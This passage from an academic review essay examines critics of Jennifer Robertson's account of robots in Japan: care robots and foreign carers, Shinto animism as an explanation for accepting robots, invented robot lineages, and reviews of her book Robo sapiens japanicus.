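Wright draws on Robertson more than he disputes her. He relies on her analysis of Innovation 25 and repeats her observation that the Inobe family's story includes a kidnapper who seems vaguely foreign. Both think officials have presented robots as a way to avoid immigration. Robertson studies what politicians and roboticists hope robots will do, while Wright studies what happens when the robots arrive. His findings are evidence against those hopes, and against reading her article as a forecast that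 robots will replace migrants.

Robertson and Wright also differ somewhat over public attitudes. Many of the roboticists Wright spoke to thought foreign workers would be difficult to integrate into Japanese care, but Sakura's carers and residents shared this view far less. He therefore questions the common assumption that elderly Japanese people are xenophobic and refuse foreign carers. This goes further than Robertson's warning about surveys, since it suggests that robot designers may be more worried about foreigners than the people who would use the robots. Evidence from one home cannot establish this for the whole country, and the remarks about songs show that acceptance at Sakura had limits.

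Japan restricted the entry of foreign carers but did not bar them. Wright notes that carers who came under economic partnership agreements, mostly with Southeast Asian countries, had to take the national care exam within four years and leave if they failed. Japanese carers could work without passing it, and in 2009 only about 30 percent of them held the qualification. In April 2019 Japan introduced another route, the "specified skilled worker" visa, which covers care work. The government would have had little reason to do this if it were relying on robots to keep foreign carers out.

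Wright's evidence comes from robots of the late 2010s, and he later developed the research into a book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). A newer trial of Paro had more encouraging results. Tokyo Metropolitan University (2026) reported that 85 elderly people with dementia in six group homes spent time with the robotic seal either once or three times a week for a month. The researchers assigned each home to one schedule, and professionals did not actively guide the sessions. Carers in the homes with three weekly sessions felt significantly less burdened than those in the homes with one.

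This contradicts Wright less than it might seem to. Six homes is a small sample for comparing homes, all six used Paro, and Shibata was one of the researchers. Carers can also feel less burdened while doing just as much work, for instance because the residents are calmer. Researchers would have to compare staff hours and costs in homes with and without Paro to find out whether it reduces the need for carers, Japanese or foreign. They would also have to follow the homes for longer than the few months after which many seem to lose interest.

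## Cultural explanations of robot acceptance and the critics of her reading

Robertson's third claim is that the Japanese state and industry promote the country's acceptance of robots. The main rival explanation is that Japanese people accept robots because of animism, the belief in Shinto and Buddhism that there is spirit in things. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, *kami* are spirits or forces that can dwell in mountains, trees and rocks. Frederik Schodt gave an early account in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988; quoted in the 2022 blog post *Robots rice kami in Japan animism*), where he wrote that even samurai swords and carpenters' tools have "souls". Joi Ito made a bolder claim in the MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, arguing that Shinto and Buddhism have helped Japan keep many sensibilities from before people set humanity above nature.

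Writers cite Robertson both to support and to challenge cultural explanations of robot acceptance. Lobel (2022), in *In Japan, humanoid robots could soon become part of the family*, quotes her statement that kami are present in both natural and manufactured things, and uses it to explain why Japanese people are comfortable with robots at home. Lobel also reports Robertson's argument about robots and ethnic homogeneity, but introduces her as an expert on Japan's "progressive relationship to automation", although Robertson thinks the relationship is conservative. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis, cites Robertson's book as a challenge to the assumption that Japan is inherently "robot-loving".

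### What Robertson says about Shinto

Lobel and Gray can both find support in Robertson's work. Her 2010 essay for The American Interest begins with demographics, and she writes that Japan has favoured the merging of humans and machines for the sake of fertility "above all others". She then puts Shinto "foremost" among the cultural factors beneath these pressures. She explains that kami infuse dolls, cars and robots as well as trees and animals. *Inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can also mean the most essential quality of something, even a puppet. She concludes that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe".

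Robertson accepts a version of the animism explanation and adds a political one. Both could be true, since a government can promote robots by appealing to beliefs that people already hold. But promotion would be less necessary if people already saw robots as fellow living things, and Robertson describes a lot of it. Between 2002 and 2007, for example, roboticists at Waseda University published seven volumes of *The Book of Wabot*, which she calls a cartoon "bible" on the joys of living with humanoids.

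Robertson gave religion a smaller role when White interviewed her. He asked what happens when Japanese laboratories work with foreigners to the idea that humans and robots belong to one network of animate beings. She answered that roboticists' religious orientations do not seem to affect how they collaborate, and that state and military constraints hinder collaboration far more. She was talking about laboratories, so she was not withdrawing what she had written about the public.

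### Where the Shinto claim comes from

In *Robot Companions*, Gygi criticises this part of her work most directly. He calls her three articles "otherwise excellent" but complains that all contain nearly identical, "mantra-like" passages about Shinto. He points out that scholars know so little about early Shinto that people can project almost anything onto it. He traces Robertson's picture of a gentle nature religion to a group of folklorists, anthropologists and public intellectuals who wrote from the 1970s to the 1990s. One of them, Takeshi Umehara, claimed that the original layer of Japanese belief went back to the Jōmon period, which ended around 250 BC. Because the group tied this religion to Japanese identity, their work is close to Nihonjinron, writing that explains Japan by the supposed uniqueness of the Japanese people.

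In her 2010 essay, Robertson calls Japan's ethnic homogeneity a myth, yet she also generalises about "the Japanese way of thinking".

Gygi's examples also suggest that animism explains behaviour poorly. In the early 1980s many Japanese factories held ceremonies to consecrate their robots, but they dropped the practice as robots became common, which novelty explains better than belief does. A robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which scholars had cited as evidence of Shinto attitudes, was actually a Buddhist monk. The people behind it told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and performed the service for free.

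He also draws on Akinori Kubo's fieldwork among owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. At one meeting, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen and pushed its head through. An engineer would probably have blamed a sensor, but the owner attributed it to the dog's reckless personality. Kubo thinks such reactions arise from what a particular machine does among particular people and objects, and he rejects "Japanese culture" as an explanation. The owners found AIBO enigmatic but did not attribute to it *inochi*, the concept on which Robertson's argument relies.

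Gygi weakens Robertson's account of why people accept robots but strengthens her political claim. He warns that anyone who uncritically accepts the story of friendly Japanese animists risks supporting a government fantasy of a culturally pure nation. He bases part of this argument on Robertson's 2014 article, in which she observes that robots built by Japanese engineers count as Japanese.

### Culture in the laboratory

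In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014), Šabanović asks what roboticists gain by talking about animism, rather than whether animism makes people like robots. This is a typical STS question. In 2005 she spent four months at AIST, a national research institute, mostly in the laboratory that developed Paro, and visited sixteen other laboratories to interview twenty-five researchers. They spoke in English and knew that she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have encouraged them to emphasize cultural differences. But she did not ask them about culture, and she found the same themes in their publications and in years of later observation.

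Her first case is Paro, the robotic seal designed by Shibata. In 2012 he took her to see woodcarvers and papermakers around Nanto City, and compared people's appreciation of the carvings with their appreciation of his robot. Workers trim each seal's fur by hand, but a fully automated process produces its microcontrollers, and some of its 200-odd parts come from companies around the world. Every Paro comes with a birth certificate modelled on a family register, so the city's honorary register entry for Paro looks very much like part of the product's branding.

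The second case is HRP-2, a humanoid that AIST researchers programmed to perform a folk dance, the *aizu bandaisan*. Its developers wrote that robots could preserve such traditions if no human heirs remained. In interviews they were more practical. They had worked with industrial partners for six years without finding a commercial use for the robot, and one researcher saw entertainment as a step towards robots for dangerous work. The dance was easy to program but so fast that it damaged the robot. A group of rural hotels still offered to buy HRP-2 as an attraction.

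Šabanović's third case is *kansei* robotics, in which researchers try to give robots feeling, intuition and a subjective view of the world. Researchers at Waseda describe the robot's inner faculty as *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and spirit. One professor recalled a European colleague telling him he was wrong to treat mind this way. He attributed the disagreement to animism, which in his view makes it easy for people in Japan, Korea and China to imagine a mind in a stone. Šabanović notes that such accounts leave out emotional robots from Europe and the United States, such as Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, and so make the approach seem more distinctively Asian than it is. Her observation also counts against Robertson's suggestion that "active incompleteness", the practice of letting a robot's abilities develop through its relations with people, is unique to robots built in Japan.

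Šabanović takes the term "retro-tech" from Robertson, along with the worry that new machines can disguise conservative policies, but she differs on how culture gets into the machines. Robertson mostly describes designers who build in values without noticing them, whereas the roboticists Šabanović describes invoke culture openly and alter the tradition in the process. Their reasons include funding, markets and standing among foreign scientists. In Paro's case, they stretch "craft" to include an automated production line. Šabanović's account seems to extend Robertson's argument, but it also means that the animism explanation of robot acceptance itself needs explaining.

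### A family tree for robots

*The making of national robot history in Japan* (Kovacic, 2018) examines how firms and ministries have similarly used history, giving robots a national "lineage" by linking them to *monozukuri*, a word for manufacturing with overtones of craftsmanship. Toshiba, for instance, prides itself on 140 unbroken years of monozukuri "DNA", and marked its 130th anniversary with an event at the National Science Museum that began the company's story with an old clock.

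Many of these family trees start with *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867). Šabanović reports that the dolls had become relatively obscure until the 1960s, when people used them to answer claims that Japan's technology came from elsewhere. In the 1930s, popular images of robots in Japan had shown threatening machines arriving from abroad. This history suggests that people assembled the tradition later rather than inheriting an ancient fondness for robots. In 2010 Robertson acknowledged that historians of robotics regard karakuri as entertainment rather than science, but she still presented them as an early meeting of humans and autonomous machines.

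Like Robertson, Kovacic observes that Innovation 25 treats innovation as renewal. Kovacic also cites her on neo-traditionalism in gender and family, which resembles the neo-traditionalism in corporate history. The article therefore extends Robertson's claim about promotion to material she had not covered in much detail. It also connects robots to Nihonjinron, mentioning a passage on Japanese and Western brains inspired by Tadanobu Tsunoda's *The Japanese Brain*. The roboticist Atsuo Takanishi similarly told Šabanović that Japanese people process natural sounds in the left half of the brain, and linked this to their treating everything as if it had a soul.

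### Robots with heart

Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, the anthropologist who interviewed Robertson, study engineers who want robots to have *kokoro*. Katsuno earlier did fieldwork with amateurs who build small humanoids to walk and fight in contests. According to Gygi, Katsuno found that they sensed a robot's heart when it moved in a cute, childlike way, and argued that this experience was constructed and tied to its time, not essential to Japanese society. Katsuno also argued that the state and industry use an "invented tradition" of humanoids to brand the nation, a claim close to Robertson's third.

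In a 2023 essay for Anthropology News, White describes LOVOT, a small furry robot on wheels that its maker, GROOVE X, designed to be loved. The company's founder, Kaname Hayashi, talks about extending "diversity" from skin colour and gender to robots. White reports the worry that including robots in this way may come at the expense of people. He mentions ethnographers who have pointed out that the engineers are mostly male and many of the robots are female, and others who think officials favour robots over foreign carers. Robertson made both arguments, though White does not name her there.

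Katsuno and White differ from Robertson mainly in how they treat the engineers. Gray explains that the engineers say they feel that robots feel, and that Katsuno and White take this seriously as a theory instead of looking only for the ideology behind it. They use the word *seimeikan* for a sense of life that grows out of long interaction with a robot. Gray prefers this approach and objects that Robertson, Šabanović and Kovacic have mostly treated roboticists' talk of culture as something to deconstruct. Gray thinks such talk also helps people create the conditions for living with robots.

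This complaint about emphasis is fair, but Gray's fieldwork does not undermine Robertson's scepticism. It centres partly on Robot Friendly, a scheme that since 2020 has given blue stickers to shops and cafés that admit robots. The scheme exists because owners hesitate to take their robots out, unsure whether they will be welcome or whether other customers will complain. Owners would have little reason to worry about this if everyone in Japan loved robots. The scheme's ambassador, a man of retirement age who says he could not live without his LOVOT, told Gray that its heart was one "created by the computer". He also said Japanese people may be readier than others to treat such things as family, so he believes some of the cultural explanation. But he is an enthusiast, so his views are a poor guide to what most people think.

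### Comparing Japan with other countries

Robertson wrote in 2010 that Japan led the world in accepting household humanoids, but the survey evidence in her essay does not show this. She cites data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry indicating that elderly Japanese people would choose a robot carer over a foreign one if their own children were unavailable. This compares two kinds of carer within one country, and showing that Japan is unusually fond of robots would require asking the same questions in several countries.

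Šabanović cites work that predates Robertson's essay, by Bartneck and colleagues (2005) and MacDorman (2009), as challenging the assumption that the Japanese public is "peerlessly accepting of robots". HRI researchers have continued to examine the question, and Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed two decades of HRI studies on culture and responses to robots in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*. The Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* quotes a popular formula that robots are friends to the Japanese, enemies to Europeans, servants to Americans and colleagues to the Chinese, but cautions that the research may not support such strict divisions.

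People outside Japan also show affection for machines. In 2017, Gygi watched a London audience coo over small robots that kept falling down during a dance performance. Robertson told White that owners of the Roomba, an American vacuum cleaner, tend to give it a name and a gender. These examples don't show how common such feelings are, but they make it doubtful that people need Shinto to have them.

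Šabanović works in HRI and helped bring the criticism into the field. With Bennett and Lee, she introduced the idea of "culturally robust" robots in 2014. More recently, Smith and Mansouri objected in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics* that roboticists largely equate culture with national culture, which hides differences within a country and excludes refugees and stateless people. Their objection overlaps with Robertson's concern for people whom Japan's registers leave out, although they base their alternative on research in the social and cognitive sciences. The objection also applies to surveys that report one average for "the Japanese".

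### What reviewers made of the book

Most reviewers of *Robo sapiens japanicus* admired it. Kovacic's June 2018 review praised Robertson for showing that revolutionary technology does not guarantee a social revolution. Métraux (2019), in *Asian Ethnology*, also accepted the thesis and thought the book would last. Kovacic found the book free of jargon, but Métraux thought it contained so much robotics jargon that outsiders would struggle. The book reached several disciplines. Otsuki (2020) reviewed it for the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*, and Moore (2019), in *Monstrous Pasts, Robotic Futures*, paired it with a history of the uncanny in modern Japan.

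Kovacic found the material on "cyborg-ableism" and the uncanny valley somewhat disconnected from the rest of the book. Cyborg-ableism is Robertson's term for the way robotic limbs and suits uphold the non-disabled body as the ideal. The uncanny valley is Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people recoil when something they took for human turns out to be artificial. Mori's example was a woman who shakes a hand and discovers that it is a prosthesis. Robertson told White she thinks the woman would recover within seconds, as people do when they meet unfamiliar bodies, and suggested that Mori had forgotten the disabled veterans of his youth. Her argument links the uncanny valley to disability, but not very clearly to the traditional family.

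In *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Wenger (2021) wanted more engagement with current scholarship on cyborgs, disability and technology. Borthwick, then a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo, thought the lack of a central theory made the book feel like "an impressionistic collection of observations". Robertson chose this approach. She says in the book that she does not follow a fashionable theory, and she advised White's readers to read "more literature and less social science". The lack of a grand theory may frustrate readers, but it does not by itself make the book wrong about robots.

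Borthwick's complaint about evidence is more serious. Much of the book analyses media texts, many of them from the government, and government texts can be expected to express government ideology. Robertson would presumably answer that she also studied the robots. But Borthwick says she reads their bodies as texts too, and the HRP-2 case shows that this method can miss design decisions that aren't visible in the finished machine. The engineers considered modelling HRP-2 on Astro Boy. They rejected the idea mainly because his slim, rounded body did not suit their way of building robots, and partly because they feared people would object to making a boy work.

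He also counts only two sustained pieces of ethnography in the book, Robertson's trial of a robotic exoskeleton and her visit to Wabot House, a Waseda laboratory near a military airbase. In her 2010 essay, she describes a visit to Wabot House, where she found Mitsubishi's Wakamaru doing satellite-positioning exercises. A taxi driver told her he had seen humanoids rolling around the airbase, and the staff looked uncomfortable when she mentioned this. The episode raises a good question about military research, but she did not establish whose robots the driver had seen. Robertson told White that her work rests on decades of interdisciplinary research, including ethnographic, historical and visual material. Her reply addresses the charge of superficiality better than the request for longer observation of people using robots.

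Two of Borthwick's other criticisms matter less. Like Gygi, he finds Robertson's treatment of Buddhism and Shinto too general, but her argument about gender, family and the state does not depend on the religious explanation. He also regrets that the book leaves little room for robots' own agency, though he largely accepts this because the machines can do so little.

Borthwick says Robertson simplifies Japanese politics by presenting authority as flowing from the top down, with Prime Minister Shinzō Abe standing for the state. According to Wenger, Robertson says she is not offering a full critique of the administrations that promoted robots. But her main thesis needs to explain how official values get into machines, and funding alone does not explain it. HRP-2 was publicly funded, yet engineering limits, an artist's designs, corporate partners and hoteliers looking for guests all helped determine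 what it looked like or did. Borthwick's objection does not affect Robertson's other explanation, that male engineers take conventional roles for granted, because that explanation does not depend on orders from above.
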